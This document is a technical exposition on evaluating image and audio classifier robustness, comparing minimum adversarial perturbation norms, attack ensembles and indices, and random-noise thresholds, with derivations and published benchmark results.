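Suppose a tester has found ℓ2 minimum norms for five inputs that two detectors, A and B, ought to flag:

- detector A: 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.5
- detector B: 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5

The zero is an input that the detector misses without any perturbation. To draw the robustness-perturbation curve, the tester counts the norms above each budget:

| Budget (ε) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
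|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 80% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Detector B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Detector A has a higher mean norm than detector B (0.50 against 0.34) but a lower median (0.30 against 0.40), so the two measures disagree about which detector is more robust. The median is the budget at which the curve drops below 50%. The mean is the area under the curve, since each input adds a strip one fifth high and as long as its minimum norm. A's higher mean is due entirely to the input at 1.5. If that norm were 3.0, A's mean would rise to 0.80 and its median would stay at 0.30.

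Which detector is better depends on the size of the perturbations one expects. B is more robust at budgets from 0.2 to just under 0.4, and A is more robust from 0.4 until its curve reaches zero. Neither the mean nor the median shows this. If the attack fails on some inputs, the mean is undefined unless the tester assigns those inputs a value, but the median is still defined as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the inputs.

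### Ensembles and rankings over the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues built their 2026 evaluation around these curves. They used seven minimum-norm search methods, with three to six available for each of the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. They ran each method in its basic form, then aimed it at each of the nine most likely wrong classes and, where the method allowed it, restarted it from five random points. They limited each run to 1,000 queries, counting every forward or backward pass through the model as one. For each image, they kept the smallest successful perturbation from any run. They call the curve drawn from the norms of these perturbations the attack frontier.

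Running everything is expensive, so they looked for cheaper combinations. Their Attack Optimality Index, which follows the score in AttackBench, compares an attack's curve with the frontier:

AOI = (ρ₀ · ε₀ − S) / (ρ₀ · ε₀ − S*)

Here ρ₀ is the accuracy on unaltered inputs, ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, S is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and S* is the area under the frontier over the same range. The index is 1 if the attack matches the frontier and 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀.

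An attack with an index of 99% can return norms more than 1% larger than the best ones found. For example, if detector A's norms are the frontier, then ρ₀ is 0.8, ε₀ is 1.5 and S* is 0.5. An attack that returned twice the correct norm for every input would have an area of 0.7 up to ε₀, and so an index of 0.5/0.7, or 71%.

A greedy procedure started with no attacks and repeatedly gave more queries to whichever run raised the average index most per extra query. It produced combinations that used 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, each an extension of the one before. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) had already automated the choice of attacks, but for a single budget. Scionis and colleagues chose their combinations on 17 defended classifiers and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images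 for each. The average index on the two groups always differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the combinations weren't merely fitted to the first 17.

AutoAttack works at one budget at a time, so for the comparison they ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the points with straight lines. The table counts the held-out defences on which the 12,000-query combination did at least as well as AutoAttack:

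| Norm | Whole curve (AOI) | Standard budget only | Mean advantage at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

The ℓ2 result is the most persuasive, because the 4,000-query version already did as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 curves. At the standard budget, the largest gap was on an ImageNet model, where AutoAttack left a robust accuracy of 20.3% and the new combination left 15.5%. Under ℓ∞, the norm that most defences and attacks were designed for, AutoAttack remains slightly better at the standard budget. It also uses fewer queries there, because it stops working on an image once it succeeds. Its average on the held-out models ranged from 192 to 7,006 queries per image. The whole-curve comparison is somewhat biased towards the new combinations, because the frontier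 consists of the attacks they were drawn from and excludes AutoAttack's results.

The same paper uses AutoAttack to show how much a ranking depends on the budget. Across the budgets tested, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two under ℓ∞. Some movement is inevitable, since the ranking at a budget near zero is by ordinary accuracy. Under ℓ∞, only one pair of defences changed order above the standard budget, so most of the movement under that norm must happen below it.

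To rank defences without picking a budget, Scionis and colleagues propose a Defense Optimality Index. For each image, they take the largest minimum norm among the defences, then draw the curve of an imaginary defence with those norms. The index is the area under a real defence's curve divided by the area under the imaginary one's. These areas are mean norms, so the index is a ratio of means, and a few large norms can dominate it. In the five-input example, the imaginary detector's norms are 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.5, with a mean of 0.56. Detector A gets an index of 89% and detector B 61%, even though B is more robust at budgets between 0.2 and 0.4.

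The index also depends on the choice of norm. The CIFAR-10 defence that ranked first under ℓ∞ ranked 16th of 20 under ℓ2. Another, trained against ℓ1 perturbations, ranked first under ℓ1, third under ℓ2 and 16th under ℓ∞.

The paper suggests a way to save queries when comparing a new defence with an established one. If the new defence's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below the established one's after 12,000, the tester can reject it, because further queries can only lower its curve. This doesn't prove that the new defence is worse, because the established defence's curve is also only an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it. A proof would need a certified lower bound for the established defence. The attack pool contains only white-box gradient methods, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't properly test a defence whose gradients are misleading or missing.

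## Measuring how much random noise it takes

An adversarial search produces a single perturbation, and its norm is the number to report. Random noise varies between draws, and at most noise levels some draws defeat the detector and others don't. A result for random noise therefore needs to include a failure rate, μ, as well as a norm and a unit.

Franceschi and colleagues give a general definition. Choose a distribution for the noise, draw v from it, and multiply v by a scale α. The noise threshold of an input x is

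the smallest α ≥ 0 such that P(the answer on x + αv differs from the answer on x) ≥ μ

If no scale reaches the rate μ, the threshold is infinite. This can happen even with a very simple detector. The brightness detector gives a vertical line a score of 0.10, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each of the four pixels changes that score by a Gaussian amount, also with standard deviation σ. The detector fails when the score falls by 0.10 or more. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the thresholds are:

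| Failure rate (μ) | 1% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise threshold (σ) | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.148 | 0.395 | none |

Half of the draws raise the score however strong the noise is, so the failure rate never reaches 50%. If one tester sets the threshold at a 1% failure rate and another at 40%, their thresholds for the same detector would differ by a factor of nine. The noise sizes that Fawzi and colleagues measured on handwritten fours and fives are 1% thresholds, while Szegedy and colleagues reported a noise level at which a network failed on about half of its images.

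### Kinds of noise and their peaks

The threshold also depends on the distribution. Testers mostly choose among five kinds of noise:

- White Gaussian noise changes every value independently, with the same standard deviation σ.
- Uniform noise in a box changes every value independently by an amount between −a and a.
- A random direction on a sphere has a fixed ℓ2 norm R. The usual recipe is to draw white Gaussian noise and rescale it.
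- Coloured noise has correlated values, so a tester can give it the frequency content of the signal, as with a low rumble under music.
- Sparse noise changes only a share q of the values, here by a or −a.

They differ in how far the peak (the ℓ∞ norm) exceeds the RMS size. The last column is for an input of 1.3 million values, about thirty seconds of audio at 44,100 samples per second.

| Noise | RMS size | Peak | Peak ÷ RMS |
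|---|---|---|---|
| White Gaussian | about σ | about σ√(2 ln d) | about 5.3 |
| Uniform in a box | about a/√3 | just under a | about 1.7 |
| Direction on a sphere | exactly R/√d | about (R/√d) · √(2 ln d) | about 5.3 |
| Coloured Gaussian, constant σ | about σ | at most about σ√(2 ln d) | 5.3 or less |
| Sparse | about a√q | a | 1/√q, or 10 if q is 1% |

The expression σ√(2 ln d) is an upper bound on the expected value of M, the largest of d Gaussian values. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) has a short proof. For any λ > 0,

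λ · E[M] ≤ ln E[exp(λM)] ≤ ln(d · exp(λ²σ²/2)) = ln d + λ²σ²/2

The first step uses Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest of the d exponentials with their sum. Dividing by λ and setting λ = √(2 ln d)/σ, which minimizes the right-hand side, gives E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln d).

For 1.3 million samples, ln d is about 14.1 and the bound is 5.3σ, which is a little high. A correction term in *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) lowers it to about 4.9σ for the largest positive value. The ℓ∞ norm also counts negative values, which has roughly the effect of doubling d and raises the corrected figure to about 5.1σ.

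The ℓ∞ size of Gaussian noise depends on the length of the signal, because d appears in the formula. The noise peaks at about 4.6σ over one second of audio, 5.3σ over thirty seconds and 6.1σ over an hour, even though its RMS size stays at σ and it gets no louder. The peak of uniform noise can't exceed a, however long the signal is.

A report that gives "Gaussian noise of size 0.10" should therefore say whether 0.10 is the standard deviation or the peak. Suppose an attacker defeats a detector of thirty-second clips by moving every sample by 0.01, and Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of 0.10 to defeat it. The noise-to-adversarial ratio is 10 by RMS size and more than 50 by ℓ∞ norm. Dividing the noise's standard deviation by the attack's ℓ∞ norm mixes two norms, and gives the right RMS ratio here only because the attack moves every sample by the same amount.

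For inputs with many values, white Gaussian noise is nearly interchangeable with noise that has a fixed norm and a random direction. The norm of a Gaussian draw varies by about 1/√(2d) of its typical size, which is 1.3% for 3,072 values but 35% for four. The brightness detector's 1% threshold of 0.043 can therefore be lower than its adversarial RMS size of 0.05, because a few draws are much larger than σ. Fixed-norm noise with an RMS size of 0.043 would never defeat the detector.

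The proof of the bound on the peak doesn't require the values to be independent, so it also covers coloured noise. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* adds that independent values are asymptotically the worst case, so correlation tends to lower the peak. Noise that holds each value for 100 samples has only 13,000 independent values in a thirty-second clip, so its peak is about 4.4σ. But if the noise follows the loudness of the music, σ varies along the clip. Noise confined to the loudest tenth of the samples, with standard deviation σ there, has a peak of about 4.9σ, which is fifteen times its RMS size of 0.32σ over the whole clip.

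For sparse noise, Franceschi and colleagues draw uniformly from the ℓ1 ball, the set of perturbations whose absolute changes add up to at most 1. The noise changes every value, but a few much more than the rest.

To find out whether the kind of noise matters, a tester has to compare different kinds at the same size. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of resistance to random perturbations, tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier with uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise (Laplace noise has more extreme values than Gaussian). The table gives the share of noisy images that it still classified correctly, counting only images that it got right without noise:

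| Nominal radius | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 97.64% | 76.19% | 61.65% | 47.07% |
| Gaussian | 96.16% | 61.88% | 44.2% | 30.6% |
| Laplace | 96.04% | 60.98% | 43.24% | 29.79% |

Linear interpolation between the points gives a 50% failure rate at a radius of about 0.116 for uniform noise and 0.093 for Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise may have needed a smaller radius only because it was larger at any given radius. If its standard deviation equalled the nominal radius and the software clipped every value at that radius, its RMS size was 0.72 times the radius, compared with 0.58 times for uniform noise. Both thresholds then correspond to an RMS size of about 0.067, and this close agreement makes the difference in size the likely explanation.

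### How many draws

To estimate the failure rate on one input, a tester draws noise n times and counts the failures. If there are none, the true rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of n draws without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero failures therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the rate. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reading about operations without complications. For a detector, 100 draws without a failure still allow a failure rate of 3%, and a tester needs about 300 such draws to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

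When some draws do fail, the estimated rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 500 draws, the number Fawzi and colleagues used, this is about 0.45 percentage points at a true rate of 1%. The noise threshold is less uncertain than the rate. For the brightness detector, rates of 0.55% and 1.45% correspond to σ = 0.039 and σ = 0.046, so the 1% threshold is accurate to within about 8%. The 40% threshold is much less certain, because the failure rate barely rises with σ as it approaches 50%. One standard error either way gives a σ between 0.32 and 0.51. A rate of around 10% is a better choice for this detector, because the error in the threshold is then about 6%.

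### One input or many

A tester can also draw noise once for each of many inputs and count the failures. This gives an average failure rate, which may hide large differences between inputs. An average of 2% could mean that the detector fails on 2% of draws for every input, or that it fails on every draw for 2% of the inputs. In the second case, if the inputs are songs, the same songs get past the detector every time.

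PRBench reports both kinds of rate, using 100 draws per image. Under uniform noise at a nominal radius of 0.03 (8/255 in the test settings), the CIFAR-10 classifier above was right on 97.64% of draws. But only 89.82% of the images had a failure rate of 1% or less, while 93.48% had a rate of 5% or less and 95.04% had a rate of 10% or less. These figures imply that the worst 5% of images accounted for at least 47% of all the failures.

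A hundred draws are rather few for a 1% tolerance. An image passes if it fails at most once, so an image that truly fails 2% of the time has a 40% chance of passing, and one that truly fails 0.5% of the time has a 9% chance of not passing. These errors partly cancel in the total, but the label on any single image near the limit is unreliable.

The result also depends on which inputs the tester counts. Zhang and colleagues leave out images that the classifier gets wrong without noise, and they found that the published code for an earlier training method had included them. If the tester includes such inputs, a detector that misses 5% of its unaltered inputs exceeds a failure rate of 1% at a noise level of zero.

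Each minimum adversarial norm applies to one input, so the natural comparison is with the noise threshold for the same input. The tester can then report the median ratio between the two across inputs, along with the spread of the ratios. With only one noise draw per input, the tester can compare only averages.

### Searching over noise levels

The tester can search for the noise level that defeats the detector by repeatedly halving an interval, as with an adversarial budget, but has to estimate a failure rate at each level tested.

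Reusing the draws is more efficient. The tester draws, say, 500 noise vectors of the same RMS size, finds the smallest scale at which each one defeats the detector, and sorts the 500 scales. The fifth smallest is the 1% threshold and the fiftieth smallest is the 10% threshold, so one set of searches gives the thresholds for every μ. This assumes that a vector that defeats the detector at one scale also defeats it at every larger scale. A curved boundary can break that assumption, so it is worth testing a few vectors over the whole range of scales.

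For such a check, evenly spaced levels work better than random ones. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far image editing moves a model's internal representation of a picture. With JPEG compression, they came close to the final value with five evenly spaced settings, compared with about twenty random ones. But they were measuring the largest spread over a range of settings, which is easier to find than the level where a failure rate crosses μ.

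Standard software doesn't always measure a noise threshold in this sense. Foolbox, an open-source toolbox for testing classifiers, has included attacks that raise the standard deviation of the noise until the input is misclassified. Each level adds another chance of misclassification, so smaller steps tend to produce a lower figure. If the failure rate were 1% at each of 100 levels, the search would stop before passing them all 63% of the time. Other noise attacks in Foolbox keep the size fixed and draw repeatedly. If a single misclassification counts as a successful attack, 100 draws will succeed 87% of the time on an input with a failure rate of 2%. Rauber and Bethge describe noise tests as a naive adversarial attack, and stopping at the first failure makes sense for that purpose. To estimate a threshold, a tester has to keep all the draws and count how many were misclassified.

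Clipping limits how large the noise can get, so a detector that still works at that limit may have no threshold. The tester should then report the largest noise size reached. Some of Foolbox's noise attacks set the ℓ2 size of the noise after clipping, which is the size to compare with that of an adversarial perturbation.

Rescaling doesn't undo everything that clipping does. *Noisier2Noise* (2019) points out that clipping distorts the distribution of the noise for pixels near the limits of the range. A black pixel can only get brighter, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ brightens it by 0.4σ on average. A white pixel gets darker by the same amount. In a 784-pixel image that is 80% black and 20% white, clipped noise with σ = 0.1 raises the sum of the pixels by about 19 on average, while the random variation in that sum has a standard deviation of only 1.6. A detector that relies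 on total brightness would respond almost entirely to this constant shift, and a tester who didn't check the average of the clipped noise would wrongly attribute the failure to randomness.

### Fixing the noise and measuring the error

A tester can also turn the question around and ask how bad the errors get at a given noise level. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, do this with a measure that treats the network as a black box. For a noise level σ they define

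ρ(σ) = the smallest θ such that P(error of the network on noisy inputs ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.05, ρ(σ) is an error bound that holds in 95% of noisy runs over the test set. The error is the mean squared error for networks that predict a number and the Brier score for classifiers. The Brier score compares the predicted probabilities with the correct answer and ranges from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for a completely wrong one. Repeated simulation at noise levels from σ = 0 to σ = 1, in steps of 0.01, gives an estimate of the bound.

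The noise is Gaussian, and its standard deviation for each numeric input is σ times that input's standard deviation in the data. This puts inputs with different units, such as age and blood pressure, on a common scale. Categorical inputs such as gender stay unchanged, because noise would alter the meaning of the record.

Dividing ρ(σ) by the error without noise gives a robustness curve that starts near 1. Levene and Harris fit an S-shaped function, the Gompertz curve, to each one and mark its knee, the point of greatest curvature before the steep rise. They tested five small networks. Two of them predict the US cancer death rate from the year and flu vaccination rates in 31 countries from each country's position in an ordered list. The others classify heart disease records, breast cancer cell measurements and MNIST digits. In the table, every numeric input receives noise:

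| Data | Knee (σ) | Error bound doubles at (σ) | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 0.41 | 0.055 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination | 0.26 | 0.073 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | 0.16 | not by σ = 1 | 0.28 |
| MNIST | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Their ranking, which puts cancer deaths first and MNIST last, is based on the overall index. To compute it, they rescale every fitted curve to run from 0 to 1 and measure the share of noise levels at which it lies below each of the others. Rescaling removes the size of the increase, which changes the ranking a great deal. The cancer network's error doubles at a lower noise level than any other network's, equivalent to about half a year, and its fitted curve levels off at 242 times the original error. The bound for the heart disease network, which ranks fourth, never quite doubles. The doubling points are therefore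 a better basis than the index for setting a noise threshold.

The doubling points also have a weakness, because a small error needs a smaller increase to double than a large one does. The MNIST network starts with a Brier score of 0.014 and the heart disease network with 0.106, so the MNIST error after doubling is still far below the heart disease error without noise. Levene and Harris recommend the knee for the three classifiers, but the breast cancer network's knee is at σ = 0, so its noise threshold would be zero even though its error doesn't double until σ = 0.30. Setting the threshold at a fixed error level, chosen for the application, would avoid both problems.

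The measure also averages over the whole test set before taking the 95% bound. With the test set of 1,000 MNIST images, the random differences between runs largely cancel, so the bound should be close to the average error and can't be used to detect a few images that fail on almost every draw.

They repeated the tests with noise on only a random share of the numeric inputs, which is a form of sparse noise. Multiplying σ by the square root of that share gives the RMS size, in units of each input's standard deviation:

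| Share of inputs with noise | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, σ at doubling | 0.605 | 0.433 | 0.351 | 0.303 |
| Breast cancer, RMS size | 0.303 | 0.306 | 0.304 | 0.303 |
| MNIST, σ at doubling | 0.465 | 0.282 | 0.203 | 0.153 |
| MNIST, RMS size | 0.232 | 0.199 | 0.176 | 0.153 |

The breast cancer network's error doubles at practically the same RMS noise size in all four tests, so it hardly matters whether the noise is sparse or dense. The MNIST network tolerates sparse noise better. The RMS size at which its error doubles is about one and a half times as large with noise on a quarter of the pixels as with noise on all of them.

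## Why random noise must be so much larger

When a decision boundary is flat, only the part of a perturbation perpendicular to it can change the detector's answer. The rest moves the input parallel to the boundary. The minimum adversarial perturbation is entirely perpendicular, but random noise in many dimensions is almost entirely parallel, so the noise has to be much larger to move the input the same distance towards the boundary.

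### The flat boundary

For a linear detector f(x) = w · x + b, the ℓ2 distance from a flagged input to the boundary is D = f(x)/‖w‖₂, as shown earlier. Dividing w by its norm gives a vector u of length 1, perpendicular to the boundary. Noise v changes the score by w · v, so it defeats the detector when

u · v ≤ −D

Suppose the noise v has length R and a random direction. Its d squared components add up to R², and because every direction is equally likely, each averages R²/d, including the one along u. The noise therefore moves the input about R/√d towards the boundary or away from it. This distance is 1/2 of the noise's length for an image with 4 values, 1/55 for 3,072 values and 1/388 for 150,528 values.

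So R has to be about √d · D before a typical draw covers the distance to the boundary. The exact threshold depends on the failure rate μ. In many dimensions, u · v is close to a Gaussian value with a standard deviation of R/√d. Let z be the number of standard deviations below zero that such a value passes with probability μ. The noise threshold is then

R = √d · D / z

and the noise-to-adversarial ratio is √d/z, in ℓ2 norm or RMS size alike:

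| Failure rate (μ) | z | d = 784 | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 9.1 | 17.9 | 126 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 12.0 | 23.8 | 167 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 21.8 | 43.2 | 303 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 111 | 219 | 1,531 |

The ratio doesn't depend on the weights or the distance D, so every linear detector with 3,072 inputs has a ratio of about 24 at a 1% failure rate, however well it was trained. This is why the ratio hardly changed in the test on handwritten fours and fives, even though the adversarial distance tripled. Those images have 784 pixels, so the formula gives 12.0, and the measured ratios were about 12, 11 and 10.

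Fawzi and colleagues ran the same test on classifiers that tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 images, for which the formula gives 23.8. The noise and adversarial sizes were 0.94 and 0.04 for the linear classifier, 0.73 and 0.03 for the quadratic one, and 0.89 and 0.04 for the cubic one. The ratios come to about 24, 24 and 22. (With adversarial sizes rounded this heavily, the agreement could easily be a bit worse than it looks.)

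Their 2015 proof for linear classifiers bounds the share of a sphere's surface that a flat cut removes, rather than using the Gaussian approximation. It holds for failure rates below 1/12. For a failure rate of 1% in 3,072 dimensions, it shows that random noise must be between 17 and 38 times as large as the adversarial perturbation.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, state the same relation for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ per value. Such noise has a typical length of σ√d, so the dimension cancels:

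D = z · σ

In their example, a linear model makes errors on 1% of noise draws at σ = 0.1, so its nearest error is 0.23 away, regardless of the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, a typical draw has a length of 0.17. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it has a length of 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error.

### Why loud noise fails at most half the time

Making the noise louder helps less and less. The table continues the example with D = 0.23 and 3,072 values, ignoring the limits on pixel values:

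| σ | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical noise length | 2.8 | 5.5 | 11 | 55 | 554 |
| Failure rate | 0.0002% | 1% | 12% | 41% | 49% |

As with the brightness detector, random noise never defeats this detector more than 50% of the time. If a draw v defeats it, v lowers the score by at least f(x). The opposite draw, −v, raises the score by the same amount, so the detector still flags the input. At most one draw in each pair can therefore succeed. The 50% limit holds for white, coloured and sparse noise at any volume, as long as v and −v are equally likely.

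Noise whose average effect on the score is zero can still defeat a detector most of the time if its effects are asymmetric. For example, noise that lowers the score by 0.2 in 90% of draws and raises it by 1.8 in the other 10% has an average effect of zero, but it defeats a detector with a score of 0.1 nine times out of ten. Clipping can also make the effects asymmetric.

Failure rates above 50% occur in practice, and a single flat boundary with symmetric noise can't produce them. One common reason is that the classifier has more than two classes. In a ten-class network, each class can border nine others, and noise that moves an input away from one boundary may push it across another. In the 2025 PRBench results given earlier, Gaussian noise at a nominal radius of 0.12 made an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier wrong on 69.4% of draws.

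Another reason is that the boundary may close around the input. Fawzi and colleagues give no noise figures for one type of support vector machine, because it often encloses one class in "small pockets" and assigns the rest of the space to the other. Noise may never defeat such a classifier on an input from the surrounding class, in which case the threshold is infinite. On an input inside a pocket, loud noise will almost always succeed. A detector that flags only close matches to a stored recording could plausibly behave like this. If its failure rate climbs towards 100% as the noise gets louder, √d/z can't be relied on to predict the ratio.

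### Curved boundaries

The boundary's curvature matters more for noise than for an attack because noise moves the input much farther along the boundary. In the example above, an attack moves the input 0.23, to the nearest point on the boundary. The noise moves it 5.54, nearly all of it parallel to the boundary, and over that distance the boundary may bend towards the input or away from it.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how curved the boundary can be while the √d relation still holds. They define curvature as κ = 1/r, where r is the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary at every point, from either side, without crossing it. A flat boundary has κ = 0.

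Their theorem also covers perturbations that are partly random. A tester draws a random subspace of m dimensions and searches it for the smallest perturbation that defeats the detector. This is an ordinary adversarial search when m = d, and a search in both directions along one random line when m = 1. For a flat boundary, the best perturbation in the subspace points along the projection of u onto it. The projection's length is about √(m/d), so the perturbation has to be about √(d/m) times as long as D.

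For curved boundaries, the theorem requires that

κ · D ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) · (m/d)

and concludes that the perturbation's norm lies between 0.875√ζ₁ and 1.45√ζ₂ times √(d/m) · D. The numbers ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and on how certain the conclusion should be, and for large m both are close to 1. With several classes, the condition applies to the boundary with each nearby class separately. The corners where two boundaries meet can be as sharp as they like.

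The condition in effect limits how far the boundary bends over the length of the perturbation. A boundary with radius of curvature r departs from flat by about R²/2r at a sideways distance R. When ζ₂ is close to 1, the condition requires r to be at least 5(d/m)D, so the boundary bends by at most about a tenth of D over a perturbation of length √(d/m) · D.

The theorem is much weaker for a single random line (m = 1). At the confidence setting the paper uses to illustrate ζ₁ and ζ₂, their square roots are then about 0.31 and 33. The distance to the boundary along the line could be anywhere from about a quarter of √d · D to 48 times √d · D, and the condition requires a radius of curvature of more than 16 million times D when d is 3,072. Much of this spread is unavoidable, because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it very far away. Even for a flat boundary, the average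 distance along a random line is infinite, but the median is about 1.5√d · D, so a tester who searches along random lines should report the median.

To test the prediction, Fawzi and colleagues computed both norms for 1,000 images on each of four networks, with a new random subspace for every image. The table gives the average of the measured norm divided by √(d/m) · D, followed by the standard deviation:

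| Network and images | m/d = 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/36 | 1/64 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

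Every average is between 1.00 and 1.10. The large spread for MNIST at 1/100 is about what a flat boundary would produce, since a hundredth of 784 dimensions is only about eight. The results are impressive for networks with no obvious reason to have flat boundaries, but the tests go no lower than a hundredth of the dimensions. On ImageNet, that gives the search about 1,500 directions to choose from, while ordinary random noise has only one.

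The evidence about the curvature itself is indirect. Fawzi and colleagues found it too hard to estimate κ in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices through the boundary near randomly chosen images. The boundaries looked almost straight except where two of them met. When they used the curvature of one slice in place of κ, the condition held for m equal to a thousandth of d. A slice could easily miss the most curved direction, though, and they acknowledge that a slice's curvature isn't κ.

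A perturbation can be mostly random and still be small. If it is confined to a random subspace with 1% of the input's dimensions (m = 0.01d), it needs only ten times the minimum norm, compared with hundreds of times for pure noise on an ImageNet photograph. In one demonstration, the perturbation had to be a combination of shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". This restriction left one dimension in 228, so a flat boundary would require about 15 times the minimum norm. One such combination made a network classify a photograph as "pineapple", although the altered photograph looked the same as the original.

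### Other norms and coloured noise

In the ℓ2 norm, the ratio for a flat boundary is the same whatever the detector's weights. Franceschi and colleagues proved that this is special to ℓ2. They draw noise uniformly from the ℓp ball, the set of perturbations with an ℓp norm of at most 1. For small failure rates, the ratio of the noise threshold to the smallest ℓp perturbation is, up to a constant that depends on the failure rate,

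d^(1/p) · ‖w‖_q / ‖w‖₂, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The ℓ∞ case is short enough to derive. Uniform noise between −a and a on every value changes the score by an amount with a standard deviation of a‖w‖₂/√3. An attack that changes every value by A lowers the score by A‖w‖₁. If many weights contribute, the noise is close enough to Gaussian in its effect to give a ratio of

a/A = (√3/z) · ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂

For the detector with weights (4, 2, 2, 1) used earlier, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is 9/5, or 1.8, slightly below the maximum of √4 = 2. In general the factor depends on how evenly the weights are spread:

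| Norm | Equal weights | One nonzero weight | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | √d | d | about √(2d ln d) |
| ℓ2 | √d | √d | √d |
| ℓ∞ | √d | 1 | about 0.80√d |

If a detector depends on a single value, the other 3,071 do not increase the factor in ℓ∞. If it gives equal weight to k values and ignores the rest, the factor is √k. A low ℓ∞ ratio, such as the 3 to 4 found for the music detectors in the next section, could therefore mean that the detector relies on few values. It could also come from a curved decision boundary or a search that missed the smallest adversarial perturbation.

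Coloured noise changes the ratio even in ℓ2. Let s be the share of the noise's average power that falls along u. For Gaussian noise, the ratio is 1/(z√s). White noise has s = 1/d, so its ratio is √d/z, as before. For white noise over thirty seconds of audio, 1/√s is about 1,150. If the detector responds evenly to just 1% of the frequencies and the noise is confined to the same 1%, s is a hundred times larger and the ratio falls to a tenth of its white-noise value. If the noise is confined to frequencies that the detector ignores, s is zero and no amount of noise will defeat the detector.

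Franceschi and colleagues tested the ℓp formula on a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 1,000 test images and a failure rate of 1.5%. They assumed random weights and fitted one constant (0.72), and the predictions closely followed the measured noise sizes over the whole range of p. With the same constant, the predictions were also accurate for VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet photographs. The second result is more convincing because the constant had been fitted on a different classifier and different images.

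For curved boundaries, their proof requires the boundary to fit between two parallel planes within a region around the input large enough to contain the noise. The boundary doesn't have to be smooth, which is useful because many networks have boundaries made of flat pieces with sharp edges.

They also used the theory to predict how coarsely an image's pixel values can be rounded before VGG-19 changes its label. Rounding acts roughly like uniform noise of up to half the gap between levels. The prediction was a good approximation for 8,000 photographs, most of which kept their label with only three bits per value. Three bits allow eight levels, and if these are evenly spaced, rounding changes a value by up to about 16 on the 0–255 scale, four times the usual ℓ∞ attack budget for ImageNet.

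The results fit the theory less closely in a test that added noise only to nearly white pixels. The theory predicted a ratio between half and twice √d at a 15% failure rate. Most of the 30,000 photographs roughly matched this, but those with many white pixels sometimes had higher ratios. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels are often background, so the noise no longer has a typical relation to the directions that affect the classifier's output.

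### Do errors in noise predict adversarial examples?

A tester can also use the relation D = zσ to estimate the distance to the nearest error from how often noise causes errors. If the attack finds errors at about that distance, the boundary's nearness is enough to explain them.

Ford and colleagues compared noise level with distance to the nearest error for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which Gaussian noise caused errors on 1% of draws, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. For most images, the relationship between the two was close to what a flat decision boundary would predict. They searched only within an ℓ2 distance of 1, so the comparison doesn't cover larger distances.

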